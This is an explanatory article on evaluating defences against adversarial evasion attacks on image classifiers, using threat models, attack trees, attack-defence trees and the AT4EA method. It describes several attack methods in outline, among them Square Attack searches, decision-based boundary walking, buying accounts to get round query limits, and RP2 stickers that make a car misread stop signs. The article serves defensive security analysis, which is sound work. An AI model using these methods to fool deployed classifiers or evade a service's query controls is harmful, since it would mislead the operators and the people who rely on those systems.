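# Scoring defences against evasion attacks on machine learning with attack trees and threat models

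## Evasion attacks, defences and attack trees

An evasion attack alters an input so that a trained machine-learning model gives the wrong output for it. One possible target is an online shop where sellers upload product photographs through a web page. The shop's classifier, a model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of categories, puts each photograph under a heading such as "sneaker" or "bag", and the page shows the seller a score for every heading. Yamaguchi and Aoki (2023) studied such a classifier in *Attack Tree Analysis for Adversarial Evasion Attacks*. They trained it on Fashion-MNIST, a public collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing.

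Suppose a seller wants a sneaker to appear among the bags. The seller uploads the photograph and sees a score of 0.97 for "sneaker" and 0.01 for "bag". The seller then brightens a small square of pixels, too faintly for a shopper to notice, and uploads the photograph again. If the score for "bag" has gone up, the seller keeps the change; otherwise, the seller undoes it and tries a square somewhere else. After a few hundred uploads, "bag" may have the highest score, though a person still sees a sneaker. These numbers are made up, but the procedure is close to Square Attack, a simple random search over square-shaped changes. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) describes Square Attack as state of the art among attacks that read scores.

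The finished photograph is an adversarial example. Much of the vocabulary for describing such examples comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, which maintains a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The newest version, *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2026), is a draft published on 9 November 2026 and open for comment until 18 December 2026. It sorts attacks by the kind of learning method, the stage in the model's life at which they happen, and the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. According to NIST's announcement (2026), the draft concentrates on agentic systems, meaning software that takes actions on its own.

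Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) published the latest final edition under the same title and with the same arrangement. Its glossary defines an adversarial example as a modified input that makes a deployed model misclassify or misbehave. Earlier attacks that tamper with the training data or the model's parameters are called poisoning and are a separate subject.

The glossary definition does not require the change to be small. Most research on images keeps it small so that a person still recognises the original object, but the change can also be visible and physical. Yamaguchi and Aoki describe an experiment by a Tencent security laboratory in which three small circles on a road led a Tesla's autopilot to change into the oncoming lane. Adversarial examples also predate modern image recognition. Researchers described them for spam filters in 2004, and in 2013 two groups independently found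 an efficient way to construct them for neural networks.

### Threat models

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), one of those two groups, insisted in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* that anyone who tests a classifier should first state what they assume about the attacker. Such a statement is called a threat model, and theirs covers the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. For the shop, the threat model might be that the seller wants this particular sneaker listed under "bag" (goal), sees the headings and scores but nothing of the model's internals (knowledge), and can alter any pixel slightly and upload 200 photographs a day (capability).

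Biggio and colleagues turned these assumptions into an optimisation problem. Their example was a detector of malicious PDF files, which calculates a number $g(x)$ for each file $x$ and calls the file legitimate if the number is below zero. The attacker starts from a malicious file $x_0$ and looks for the altered file

$$x^* = \arg\min_x \; g(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, x_0) \le d_{\max}.$$

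Here $d$ measures how far the altered file is from the original, and $d_{\max}$ is the largest distance the attacker can move it. In a spam filter, $d$ might be the number of changed words, since changing too many would destroy the spammer's message. A file with $g$ just below zero would already get through, but the defender could catch it again by shifting the threshold a little, so in the formula the attacker makes $g$ as low as possible. In the shop, $g$ could be the highest score of any other heading minus the score for "bag", which drops below zero when the classifier switches to "bag".

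Attackers of real systems face restrictions that a single distance does not capture. For example, someone attacking a detector of malicious PDFs can add content to a file but usually can't remove any, because the malicious part has to keep working. The line between an attacker's knowledge and capability is also partly a matter of convention. Biggio and colleagues count the classifier's answers to chosen inputs as knowledge, whereas Vassilev and colleagues count the ability to get those answers, which they call query access, as a capability.

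Every number that follows depends on the threat model, because a defence that stops one attacker may do nothing against another. Bruce Schneier made this point about computer security in general in *Attack Trees* (1999), arguing that "security" has no meaning until one also asks "Secure from whom?"

### White-box, query and proxy attacks

In a white-box attack, the attacker can see the model's internals and so can calculate $g$ and, more usefully, its gradient, which gives the rate at which $g$ changes as each pixel gets brighter. The fast gradient sign method takes one step in the direction given by the gradient. Projected gradient descent takes many small steps, and whenever a step leaves the permitted distance, it moves the image back to the edge. A seller is unlikely to have this much access unless an employee leaked the model or the shop used one that anybody can download. Vassilev and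 colleagues explain that the case is still worth studying because it tests a system, and any defence added to it, against the worst-case attacker.

The other two routes are black-box attacks, in which the attacker can't see inside the model. A query attack finds the adversarial example by sending the target many inputs and reading its outputs, as the seller did above. If the outputs include scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient by changing one pixel, sending the image and noting how far the score moved. If the target returns only the winning heading, a single small change usually reveals nothing, so the attacker often starts with a photograph that already gets the heading "bag", such as one of a real bag. The attacker blends it with the sneaker, uses repeated halving to find the mixture at which the heading changes, then moves along that boundary towards the sneaker while staying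 on the "bag" side. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* calls the two variants score-based and decision-based. Each step takes at least one upload in either case, so the attacker is limited by the query budget, the number of inputs they can send.

In a proxy attack, the attacker trains a substitute model for the same task, runs a white-box attack on it locally, and sends the result to the real target. In the formula, an estimate of $g$ replaces $g$. The attack works because models trained for the same task often make the same mistake on the same altered input, and it works better the more alike the two models are. In the literature, the substitute is usually called a surrogate model and the attack a transfer attack, though *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) uses "transfer-based attacks".

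The proxy attacker may still need some queries. Biggio and colleagues pointed out that a substitute will resemble the target more closely if it learns from labels the target has assigned, and Yamaguchi and Aoki's proxy attacker queries the shop to find out which headings exist. The two black-box routes differ in where the attacker searches for the alteration. A defence against large numbers of queries can therefore also hinder some proxy attacks, but not others.

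### Four defences

A query limit caps how many inputs one user or account may send. It mainly hinders the query attack, which needs many closely related uploads to succeed once. It also hinders a proxy attacker who relies on the target model to label a large training set. It does nothing against a white-box attacker, who needs to upload only the finished image. Among honest users, it hurts sellers with several thousand products to list.

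Stateful detection looks at the content of queries as well as their number. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) describes a system that keeps a temporary record of past queries and measures the distance from each new query to its nearest neighbours in the record. If the average distance falls below a threshold, the system treats the query as part of an attack and may ban the account, possibly after a random delay so that the attacker can't tell which query was detected. The threshold was chosen to flag 0.1% of the training images when sent in random order. Real customers don't send images in random order, though. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity Approximations* (2026) gives the example of stills from a security camera, which resemble each other for innocent reasons. Ten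 photos of one shoe would pose the same problem for the shop. Like the query limit, this defence is meant for query attacks.

Input preprocessing transforms every input before the model receives it, for instance by compressing or blurring an image. This is meant to remove a finely tuned alteration while leaving the sneaker recognisable. It works best when the attacker perfected the image on a substitute model or on a copy of the model that lacked the transformation. A query attacker receives scores that already reflect the preprocessing, so the search adjusts to it even if the attacker doesn't know it is there. The transformation may still weaken the effect of the tiny test changes from which that attacker learns. Blurring can also remove details that the classifier needs, so that it misclassifies legitimate users' images.

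Adversarial training changes the model itself. During training, the developer repeatedly generates adversarial examples against the current model, typically with white-box methods, and adds them to the training data with their correct labels. The aim is to stop small alterations from fooling the model, however they were produced. Vassilev and colleagues note that adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean data (inputs nobody has tampered with), and that generating the examples requires a lot of extra computation.

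An attacker may know about any of these defences and plan for it. A white-box attacker who learns that the shop blurs its images can include the blur when calculating the gradient. Attacks designed around a known defence are called adaptive attacks, and how far a test result can be trusted depends largely on whether the test included them.

### Attack trees

When there are several routes in and several possible defences, it is easy to spend effort in the wrong place. An attack tree shows the routes in one diagram. In Schneier's introductory example, the goal is to open a safe. This goal is the root, at the top of the tree. Below it are four alternatives: pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it badly so that it opens easily later. Any one of them is enough, so the root is an OR node. Further down, eavesdropping on the combination is an AND node, because the attacker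 must listen in on the owner's conversation and the owner must say the combination aloud. A step that the analyst doesn't break down further is a leaf.

A small tree for the shop, with invented costs at its leaves, has five nodes:

- **Goal:** the shop files the sneaker under "bag" (OR)
  - Query attack (AND)
    - Obtain enough seller accounts: $50
    - Search for the altered photograph through uploads: $150
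  - Proxy attack with a substitute model: $700

Each node's value is calculated from its children, starting at the leaves. The query attack requires both steps, so its node costs their sum, $200. The attacker can choose between the two routes and takes the cheaper one, so the goal also costs $200, and this value at the root is the attack score. Schneier used the same two rules for costs, adding the children's costs at AND nodes and taking the lowest at OR nodes. Other kinds of leaf value, such as probabilities, need other rules.

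Suppose the shop introduces a query limit, and the attacker needs so many accounts that they cost $2,000 instead of $50. The query attack now costs $2,150, but the goal costs only $700 because the attacker switches to the proxy attack. The cost of the accounts leaf has risen to forty times its original value, while the cost of the goal has risen to three and a half times. A stricter limit would make the leaf more expensive but would not change the score. The same happens in Schneier's example of a safe. The cheapest attack without special equipment is to bribe someone who knows the combination, for $20,000. Paying that person a better salary raises the price of the bribe to $80,000, but the cost of opening the safe rises only to $60,000 because threats become the cheapest method.

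Doing the arithmetic is easier than getting the tree right. Schneier warned that the numbers for the safe were illustrations and that a real analysis needs research to establish how a countermeasure changes a leaf. The analyst can also miss a route, and if that route is cheaper than the ones in the tree, the system will look safer than it is.

Evasion attacks pose a further difficulty, which led Yamaguchi and Aoki to adapt the method. An evasion attack consists of making an adversarial example and getting it into the system. The analyst can measure the first part by running the attack on the model and counting the errors. This gives an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that cause the intended mistake under the test conditions. The second part involves ordinary security steps, such as obtaining an account or reaching a camera, for which the analyst relies on past incident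 data or judgement. A score at the root can therefore combine a careful measurement with a guess, without showing which contributed more. Few people are well placed to supply both kinds of number. Yamaguchi and Aoki cite a survey of industry practitioners in which neither machine-learning engineers nor incident responders were equipped to secure their systems against these attacks.

The tree also leaves out a defence's effect on honest sellers. The score in the example is $700 whether the query limit blocks one legitimate account in ten thousand or one in three. That share is the false positive rate, and it has to be measured separately, along with any loss of accuracy on clean data. Evaluating any defence therefore means finding out how much safer the system is if the defence changes some of the leaves, and how much the defence harms legitimate users.

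## Theory: how an attack tree turns estimates into a score

Safety engineers were using trees of AND and OR nodes in the 1960s, long before Schneier applied them to attacks. They drew these "fault trees" to work out how failures of separate parts could combine to make a critical installation fail. In the early 1990s security researchers adapted them into "threat trees". Schneier's article made the method popular but explained the arithmetic only by example. In 2005 Mauw and Oostdijk defined mathematically which attacks a tree represents, and found a condition under which working upwards from the leaves gives the right answer. *Attack–defense trees* (Kordy, Mauw and colleagues, 2014) recounts this history and adds the defender's actions to the tree.

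### Attack-defence trees

A plain attack tree contains only the attacker's steps. Changing a leaf, as with the shop's query limit, gives the new cost but doesn't show what the defence is or how an attacker might get round it. Kordy and colleagues therefore allow countermeasures at any level of the tree. The attacker can counter a countermeasure, the defender can counter that, and so on. In their data centre example, the company locks its doors, burglars force the locks or obtain a key, and the company hires a guard. The burglars can then bribe or overpower the guard, or steal the guard's keys, so the company installs cameras.

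If the attacker can't disable a countermeasure, the attack has infinite cost. If the attacker can, disabling it adds to the cost of the other steps. Kordy and colleagues give an example in which two steps cost 5 and 7 and disabling the countermeasure costs 6, for a total of 18. In the shop, the seller must buy one account ($50) and search for the altered photograph ($150), and the query limit blocks the search unless the seller buys more accounts for another $1,950. The total is still $2,150, but the diagram now shows that most of it is spent on getting round the limit.

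This rule assumes that a countermeasure either stops an attack completely or has no effect, which fits a locked door better than a blur that stops half of all adversarial examples. For a partial defence, the analyst would normally assign probabilities to the leaves and lower the one the defence affects.

### Rules for AND and OR nodes

The right rule depends on what the leaf values mean:

| Value at the root | AND node | OR node |
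|---|---|---|
| Cost of the cheapest attack | Add | Take the lowest |
| Time of the fastest attack, one step after another | Add | Take the lowest |
| Time of the fastest attack, steps in parallel | Take the highest | Take the lowest |
| Skill needed for the easiest attack | Take the highest | Take the lowest |
| Probability of the likeliest attack | Multiply | Take the highest |
| Probability that at least one attack works if the attacker tries them all | Multiply | Multiply the chances of failure and subtract from 1 |

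For an OR node whose children have probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, the last two rules are

$$p_{\text{best}} = \max(p_1, \dots, p_n) \qquad \text{and} \qquad p_{\text{any}} = 1 - (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_n).$$

*Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga, 2022) gives the example of a thief who wants a PIN. The thief can steal the notebook that contains it, which works with probability 0.07, or use a cryptographic attack with two steps, whose probabilities of 0.95 and 0.01 multiply to 0.0095. Stealing the notebook is therefore the attack most likely to succeed. If the thief tries both and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one works is about 0.079.

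Working upwards is legitimate for costs because of the distributive law, the condition that Mauw and Oostdijk identified. If an attacker must pay $a$ and then choose between $b$ and $c$, then

$$a + \min(b, c) = \min(a + b,\; a + c).$$

The analyst can discard the more expensive of $b$ and $c$ without looking at the rest of the tree, and needs to visit each node only once. The same law holds for multiplying probabilities and taking the highest. It does not hold for the "at least one" rule, which Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues treat separately, although that rule can also be calculated from the bottom up when the branches are independent.

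Independence is a strong assumption. Suppose a seller has a 0.5 chance of obtaining an account and a 0.5 chance of finding a successful alteration. Multiplying gives 0.25, but the true figure is 0.5 if the sellers who can obtain an account are exactly the ones who can find an alteration, and zero if they are exactly the ones who can't. An analyst can avoid this problem by defining the second leaf as the chance of finding the alteration *given* that the seller already has an account. Few published leaf values are conditional in this way, because whoever measured the attack on the model usually had no reason to think about accounts.

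### Steps that two branches share

Sometimes the same step appears in two places, and then the bottom-up calculation can go wrong even if every leaf value is exact. Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg (2025), in *A Unified Compositional View of Attack Tree Metrics*, describe an intruder who must pass a turnstile and then a secured door. At the turnstile, the intruder can distract the guard for $30 or use a forged badge, which costs $100. At the door, the choice is between following an employee in for $80 and using a forged badge. The bottom-up method takes the cheaper option at each barrier:

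$$\min(30, 100) + \min(100, 80) = 110.$$

However, one forged badge opens both barriers, so the cheapest attack costs $100. The method missed this because it selects the cheapest option at each barrier separately, and the badge was not the cheapest at either. If it had selected the badge at both, it would have counted the cost twice. The AND and OR labels also don't record whether the badge can be reused. If the turnstile kept the badge, the intruder would need a second one and $110 would be correct.

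With costs, counting a step twice can only make an attack look more expensive than it is. Probabilities can go wrong in either direction. Suppose the query attack and the proxy attack both require a seller account, which the attacker obtains with probability 0.5. Given an account, the query attack works with probability 0.8 and the proxy attack with probability 0.6, independently of each other. The two branches come to 0.4 and 0.3, and the "at least one" rule gives

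$$1 - (1 - 0.4)(1 - 0.3) = 0.58.$$

This can't be right, since the attacker has only a 0.5 chance of getting an account at all. The calculation wrongly gave the attacker two separate chances of obtaining the same account. Factoring out the shared account step gives the correct figure, 0.5 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.4) = 0.46. If two branches of an AND node share a step, the calculation multiplies by that step's probability twice, so the result is too low.

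The mistake can also lead the defender to guard the wrong route. In *Efficient attack–defense tree analysis using Pareto attribute domains*, Fila and Wideł analyse a theft from a bank account in which a single phishing attack yields both the user name and the password. The bottom-up method counts phishing twice and gives a fastest attack of 135 units of time, in which the thief forces the victim to reveal the PIN, steals the card and withdraws cash. If phishing is counted once, the fastest attack goes through online banking and takes 125 units.

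An analyst can get the right answer by listing every minimal attack, which is a set of steps that succeeds but would fail if any one were left out, and valuing each set with every step counted once. The number of such sets can grow exponentially with the size of the tree. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues instead convert the tree into a binary decision diagram, a compact graph in which each path shows which steps the attacker takes and ends in success or failure. These diagrams are usually small in practice but can also become exponentially large. They also prove that finding a smallest successful attack in a tree with shared steps is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that runs in polynomial time on all such trees. Shared steps cause no difficulty for some measures, such as the skill an attack requires. That value is the highest skill required by any of its steps, so counting a step twice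 doesn't change it.

### One defence, four reductions in risk

Even with no shared steps, the score depends on which OR rule the analyst chooses. Suppose there are three routes, with success probabilities of 0.05 for the white-box attack, 0.2 for the proxy attack and 0.5 for the query attack. A defence then removes the query route completely and leaves the others as they were. (No real query limit is this clean, and the numbers are made up.)

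| How the analyst combines the routes | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best route | 0.5 | 0.2 | 60% |
| All routes tried independently | 0.62 | 0.24 | 61% |
| Average with weights 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 | 0.365 | 0.065 | 82% |
| The same average, with the remaining weights rescaled to sum to 1 | 0.365 | 0.1625 | 55% |

The best-route rule describes an attacker who knows all three probabilities and makes one attempt. When the query route closes, this attacker switches to the proxy attack. The rule is the natural choice for a defender who worries about one capable opponent, but the score doesn't reflect progress against any route other than the attacker's best one. For example, halving the proxy attack's success rate to 0.1 while the query route is still open would leave the score at 0.5.

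The score of 0.62 is 1 − 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.5, the probability that at least one attack works if the attacker tries each route once. This calculation is valid only if the outcomes are independent, which is doubtful if all three attacks exploit the same weakness in the model. If the proxy and white-box attacks worked only in cases where the query attack also worked, they would add nothing to the attacker's chances, and the score would be 0.5. If no two attacks ever worked in the same case, the score would be 0.75.

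The weights in an attack tree, such as the one Yamaguchi and Aoki built for evasion attacks, can describe a population of attackers or the defender's uncertainty about what a single attacker will do. Here, the first reading means that 10% of attackers use the white-box route, 30% the proxy route and 60% the query route. Once the query route is closed, the analyst has to decide what happens to the 60% who used it. Leaving the other weights unchanged assumes that these attackers give up or keep trying something that no longer works, and the 82% reduction depends on this assumption. Rescaling the weights assumes that they move to the other two routes in the existing proportions, one quarter to the white-box attack and three quarters to the proxy attack. If they all moved to the proxy attack, which works better for the attacker, the score would be 0.185 and the reduction 49%.

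Rescaling can also make a system score as less safe after a defence closes a route. Suppose the defence removes the white-box route instead. The rescaled average is (0.06 + 0.3) / 0.9 = 0.4, higher than the original 0.365. This increase would be correct if the attackers using the white-box route had been choosing badly and the defence pushed them towards a more effective attack. But an analyst who rescales out of habit, to make the weights sum to one, assumes this without meaning to.

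All these scores also depend on what counts as an attempt. If the proxy attack works with probability 0.2 each time and the seller can make five independent attempts, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 0.67. If a poor substitute model would make all five attempts fail together, the probability stays near 0.2. A probability at a leaf therefore needs a unit, such as per upload, per account or per attacker per month, and a defence can look much better in one unit than in another.

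### Defender budget against attacker cost

None of these scores shows how much the shop should spend. For that, *Attack-Defense Trees with Offensive and Defensive Attributes* (2025) gives a method for listing the worthwhile combinations of defender spending and attacker cost. For each set of defences, the method assumes that the attacker sees what the defender has bought and chooses the cheapest attack that still works. It then drops a combination if another has lower defender spending without a lower attacker cost, or a higher attacker cost without higher defender spending. The remaining combinations form the Pareto front.

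Suppose that in the shop the query attack costs $200 and the proxy attack $700, while the white-box attack requires a bribe of $1,800 for a copy of the model. The shop can buy three defences:

- a query limit, for $1,000, which raises the cost of the query attack to $2,150;
- input preprocessing, for $2,000, which raises the cost of the proxy attack to $2,500;
- tighter control of the model files, for $500, which raises the cost of the white-box attack to $5,000.

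There are eight possible purchases:

| Defences | Shop spends | Cheapest attack | On the front? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $200 (query) | Yes |
| File control | $500 | $200 (query) | No |
| Query limit | $1,000 | $700 (proxy) | Yes |
| Query limit and file control | $1,500 | $700 (proxy) | No |
| Preprocessing | $2,000 | $200 (query) | No |
| Preprocessing and file control | $2,500 | $200 (query) | No |
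| Query limit and preprocessing | $3,000 | $1,800 (white-box) | Yes |
| All three | $3,500 | $2,150 (query) | Yes |

With a budget of $2,000, the shop should buy the query limit and keep the other $1,000. File control is the cheapest defence, but it adds nothing to the attacker's cost until the other two are in place, and then it adds $350. A shop that tested each defence separately would find that only the query limit helped, and might never buy the others.

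Checking every combination is easy with three defences, but with thirty there are more than a billion. The bottom-up algorithm avoids most of them by keeping a short list of pairs at each node. At an OR node controlled by the attacker, it combines every pair from one child with every pair from the other, adds the defender's costs, keeps the lower of the two attacker's costs, and discards any pair that another one beats. In the shop, the query node starts with the pairs (0, 200) and (1,000, 2,150), and the proxy node with (0, 700) and (2,000, 2,500). Combining them gives (0, 200), (1,000, 700), (2,000, 200) and (3,000, 2,150). The algorithm discards the third pair, which stands for preprocessing alone, before it reaches the white-box route. When branches share steps, this method can fail for the reasons given above, and a second algorithm works on a decision diagram instead.

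The paper applies the method to theft from a bank account. If the defender spends nothing, the cheapest attack is at a cash machine and costs 90. If the defender spends 30 to cover the keypad, the attacker switches to online banking, which costs 150. If the defender also adds text-message authentication, the attacker returns to the cash machine with a hidden camera that defeats the covered keypad, at a cost of 165. An earlier analysis reported only the 165, which in effect gives the defender an unlimited budget.

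Fila and Wideł compute Pareto fronts from the attacker's side, over measures such as time and probability of success. In their version of the theft, the phishing attack takes 125 units of time and succeeds with probability 0.114. Forcing the victim to reveal the PIN takes 135 units and succeeds with probability 0.057, so it is excluded from the front because it is slower and less likely to succeed. This kind of pruning becomes less effective as measures are added. For *m* separate measures, Fila and Wideł construct a tree with 2 to the power *m*/2 attacks, none of which beats another.

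In all these fronts the attacker picks a plan and sticks to it. *Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers* (2026) models an attacker who can change course after each failure. The defender divides a fixed amount of protection among several controls. The attacker knows the division and repeatedly chooses which control to attack next, based on which ones are within reach and how often each attempt has failed. Success at time $T$ is worth $e^{-\lambda T}$ to the attacker, where $\lambda$ sets how quickly that value falls, so a defence helps even if it only slows the attack. This suits a query limit, which a patient seller can often outlast. The total protection is fixed because extreme settings would also hurt legitimate users. Fixing it keeps the model solvable, but somebody still has to decide how much inconvenience the total represents.

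### Return on investment and return on attack

Older work on defence trees, which attach countermeasures only to the leaves, put everything into money. Bistarelli, Fioravanti and colleagues (2012), in *Evaluation of complex security scenarios using defense trees and economic indexes*, start from the expected annual loss from an attack. This is the value of the asset, times the share of it that one attack destroys, times the number of attacks per year. Their example is a server whose data is worth €100,000. A denial-of-service attack, which makes the server unavailable, destroys 7% of that value and happens once a year, so the expected loss is €7,000. Two indices then describe a countermeasure that prevents a share $r$ of the damage:

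$$\text{return on investment} = \frac{\text{annual loss} \times r - \text{cost of defence}}{\text{cost of defence}}$$

$$\text{return on attack} = \frac{\text{attacker's gain} \times (1 - r) - \text{cost of attack}}{\text{cost of attack}}$$

An intrusion detection system costs €1,500 and prevents 69% of the damage, so its return on investment is (4,830 − 1,500) / 1,500 = 2.22. The attacker pays €4,000 for the attack and would gain €30,000 if there were no defence. With the system in place, the return on attack is about 1.33, so the attack is still profitable. Anti-virus software, which in this example costs €450 and prevents 98% of the damage, lowers the return on attack to −0.85, so a rational attacker would choose another target.

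The two indices can rank defences differently. An attacker who intercepts customers' traffic causes an expected annual loss of €4,000, and the defender can either authenticate network addresses or install access control. Authentication costs €250 and prevents 30% of the damage, for a return on investment of 3.80. Access control costs €900 and prevents 70%, for a return of 2.11. Access control saves more after its own cost, €1,900 a year against €950, but return on investment is higher for authentication because dividing by the cost favours cheap defences. Return on attack, where lower is better for the defender, is 2.60 for access control and 7.40 for authentication, so it favours access control.

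Combining countermeasures requires another assumption, about how much their effects overlap. Bistarelli and colleagues say only that the joint reduction lies between the larger individual reduction and the sum of the two, capped at 100%, but their examples use the capped sum. The intrusion detection system prevents 69% of the damage from denial of service and an identification token prevents 35%, so together they would prevent all of it. If the two worked independently, they would prevent about 80%. Defences against evasion attacks may overlap even more, since a query limit and stateful detection mostly stop the same attackers.

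Bistarelli and colleagues also acknowledge that the number of attacks per year is hard to estimate, because organisations rarely publish attack data for fear of damaging their reputation. Return on investment depends directly on this estimate. If denial of service happened once every five years instead of once a year, the expected loss would be €1,400, and the intrusion detection system would lose money.

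### Correct arithmetic, uncertain inputs

Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues prove that the bottom-up method gives the same value as listing every minimal attack, provided the tree has no shared steps and the rule obeys the distributive law. The decision-diagram method extends this result to trees with shared steps for measures such as cost and most likely attack. Both guarantees cover only the calculation, so they hold even if the leaf values are meaningless.

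Dang, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2024), in *Fuzzy quantitative attack tree analysis*, call this a key bottleneck, since analysts rarely know the leaf values exactly. Their method replaces each number with a fuzzy number, which grades every possible value by how plausible it is, and carries the grades up to the root. Even a plain range shows the benefit. If the query attack in the three-route example has a success probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the attacker tries all three routes independently, the score before the defence is between about 0.47 and 0.77. Removing the query route then cuts the score by 49% to 69%, a spread that a single figure of 61% would hide. But someone still has to supply the range, and the calculation won't show whether the true value lies outside it.

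Analysts may disagree about what a leaf is. *An ontological lens on attack trees* (2025) notes that some of the literature treats leaves as actions and some as subgoals. For the shop, "seller account" could mean opening an account or having one. An attacker who has an account can use it for both black-box routes, but one who must open an account for each route has to do that step twice. Whether the tree has a shared step can therefore depend on how the leaf is worded.

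Leaving out a route distorts the score more than an imprecise leaf does. Suppose the analyst forgot that a seller could put a small sticker on the shoe before photographing it, an attack that works with probability 0.4. Once this route is included, removing the query attack lowers the score under the best-route rule from 0.5 to only 0.4, a reduction of 20% instead of 60%. Schneier's remedy was to have other people add to the tree, over several months if necessary. Language models can now do some of this work, but *ThreatForest* (2026), which describes a system that uses them to draft attack trees, warns that they can invent steps that don't apply to the target. A panel of language models also scored the drafts, and the paper acknowledges that such judges can miss the same problems as the model that generated them. An engineer can see an invented step in the diagram and delete it, but a missing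 route is harder to catch because nothing in the finished tree shows that it was left out.

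## A weighted attack tree built for evasion attacks

Analysts are especially likely to miss routes when they study evasion attacks, because few of them know both the attack algorithms and ordinary security. Yamaguchi and Aoki therefore designed AT4EA ("attack trees for evasion attacks"), a method in which the analyst derives the routes from a list of published algorithms.

Others had already adapted attack trees to machine learning. In *A Proposal of Threat Analysis for Adversarial Machine Learning*, Morikawa, Shimizu and colleagues (2019) described a tree for estimating how likely attacks on a machine learning system are. The tree can also represent attacks made through a substitute model. They wanted developers with no security expertise to finish an analysis within a few hours.

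Yamaguchi and Aoki's main objection to ordinary attack trees is that each leaf holds one probability, whether it comes from a test of an attack algorithm or from past data such as annual crime reports. Retraining the model changes the algorithm's error rate but not the chance that somebody can reach a stop sign. AT4EA keeps the two numbers in separate leaves, so the analyst can replace one without changing the other.

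Ordinary trees also have no way to represent the properties that determine which attacks an algorithm can be used in. For example, an attacker who can only put stickers on a sign can't use an algorithm that makes tiny changes to every pixel of a digital image.

### The nodes, from the goal to the leaves

The paper's main example is an attacker who wants the sign classifier in a self-driving car to misread a stop sign. This goal is the root. Below it are four layers of attribute nodes, which sort attacks by the kind of algorithm they need:

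- **Physical or digital.** A physical attacker alters the sign. A digital attacker inserts altered images between the car's camera and its classifier.
- **Individual or universal.** The attacker computes an individual alteration for one particular input, and a universal one once for use on any input.
- **One-step or iterative.** One-step algorithms are fast, which matters to someone altering a live camera feed. Iterative ones take longer but usually need smaller changes.
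- **White-box, proxy or query.** This layer describes the attacker's access to the model.

Yamaguchi and Aoki based these attributes on a survey by Machado, Silva and Goldschmidt, *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020), but changed some of the categories. AT4EA has no branch for the survey's "grey-box" attacker, who knows the classifier but not the defence. Someone who has downloaded the model but doesn't know that the operator blurs every image would have to go under "white-box", together with attackers who know about the blur and can plan for it.

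Under the attributes come the scenarios, each of which is a concrete plan of attack. The scenario for the stop sign is a sticker attack, and its path through the tree looks like this:

- **Goal:** the car misreads the stop sign
  - Physical
    - Individual
      - Iterative
        - White-box
          - **Scenario:** sticker attack (AND)
            - Algorithms (any one): RP2, adversarial patch
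            - Conventional steps (all): get information about the model, put the stickers on the sign

Every scenario has these two lists as its children and succeeds only if both do. The list of algorithms succeeds if at least one algorithm fools the classifier, and the list of conventional steps succeeds if the attacker completes all of them. In the paper's text, the attacker can choose between the two algorithms shown, but the paper's diagram and table include only RP2.

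*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) presents Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), an algorithm developed for road signs. RP2 uses the classifier's gradient to find where changes to the sign have the most effect, then confines the alteration to patches there, which the attacker can shape to resemble graffiti. It optimises the patches over many photographs taken from different distances and angles, with brightness and cropping varied artificially, so that the same stickers work as the car approaches. The optimisation also penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce. The attacker then prints the patches, cuts them out and sticks them on the sign.

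These details explain the scenario's attributes. The alteration is physical and made for one sign, the attacker can take as long as needed to compute it, and the algorithm needs the gradient.

### From a table of algorithms to a tree

The analyst starts with a matrix that has one row per algorithm and one column per attribute. The row for the fast gradient sign method, for example, contains "digital", "individual", "one-step" and "full" knowledge of the model. The analyst fills in the matrix from the research literature because, according to Yamaguchi and Aoki, there is no standard catalogue of these algorithms. The US non-profit MITRE runs ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, but Yamaguchi and Aoki found that it describes attackers' procedures without specifying which algorithms each could use. Its entry *Craft Adversarial Data* lists four broad classes of technique: white-box optimisation,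 black-box optimisation, black-box transfer and manual modification.

Next, the analyst writes scenarios until every algorithm in the matrix belongs to at least one. A scenario consists of a procedure, a set of attributes and the algorithms that share those attributes. Covering every algorithm guards against missing attack routes. For example, if the matrix contains an algorithm for universal physical alterations and no scenario uses it, the analyst can see that a scenario is missing. This check can't catch unpublished attacks, because they aren't in the matrix.

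Finally, the analyst turns each scenario into a small tree that follows a fixed pattern, with the goal at the top, then one node per attribute in a set order, then the scenario and its two lists. The analyst merges these trees wherever they begin with the same nodes. For example, suppose two scenarios are both digital, individual and white-box, but one uses a one-step algorithm and the other an iterative one. Their trees share the goal and the nodes "digital" and "individual", and separate after that.

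The resulting conventional steps are rather abstract, so the analyst may need to break them down with ordinary attack trees. The analyst could divide "put the stickers on the sign" using two other entries in MITRE's ATLAS. *Physical Countermeasures* covers making or buying adversarial patterns printed on stickers, and *Physical Environment Access* covers getting to the place where the model's data is collected.

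### Two calculations on the same tree

AT4EA produces an attack score, which the paper calls "attack probability", and the minimum number of queries an attacker needs. Both start at the leaves:

| Node | Attack score | Minimum queries |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | error rate × ease of use | queries the algorithm needs |
| List of algorithms | highest value | lowest value |
| Conventional step | probability of success | queries the step needs |
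| List of conventional steps | product | sum |
| Scenario | product of its two lists | sum of its two lists |
| Attribute or goal | weighted sum | lowest value |

In symbols, a scenario whose algorithms have error rates $e_j$ and ease-of-use values $f_j$, and whose conventional steps have probabilities $p_k$, has the attack score

$$S = \max_j \,(e_j f_j) \times \prod_k p_k.$$

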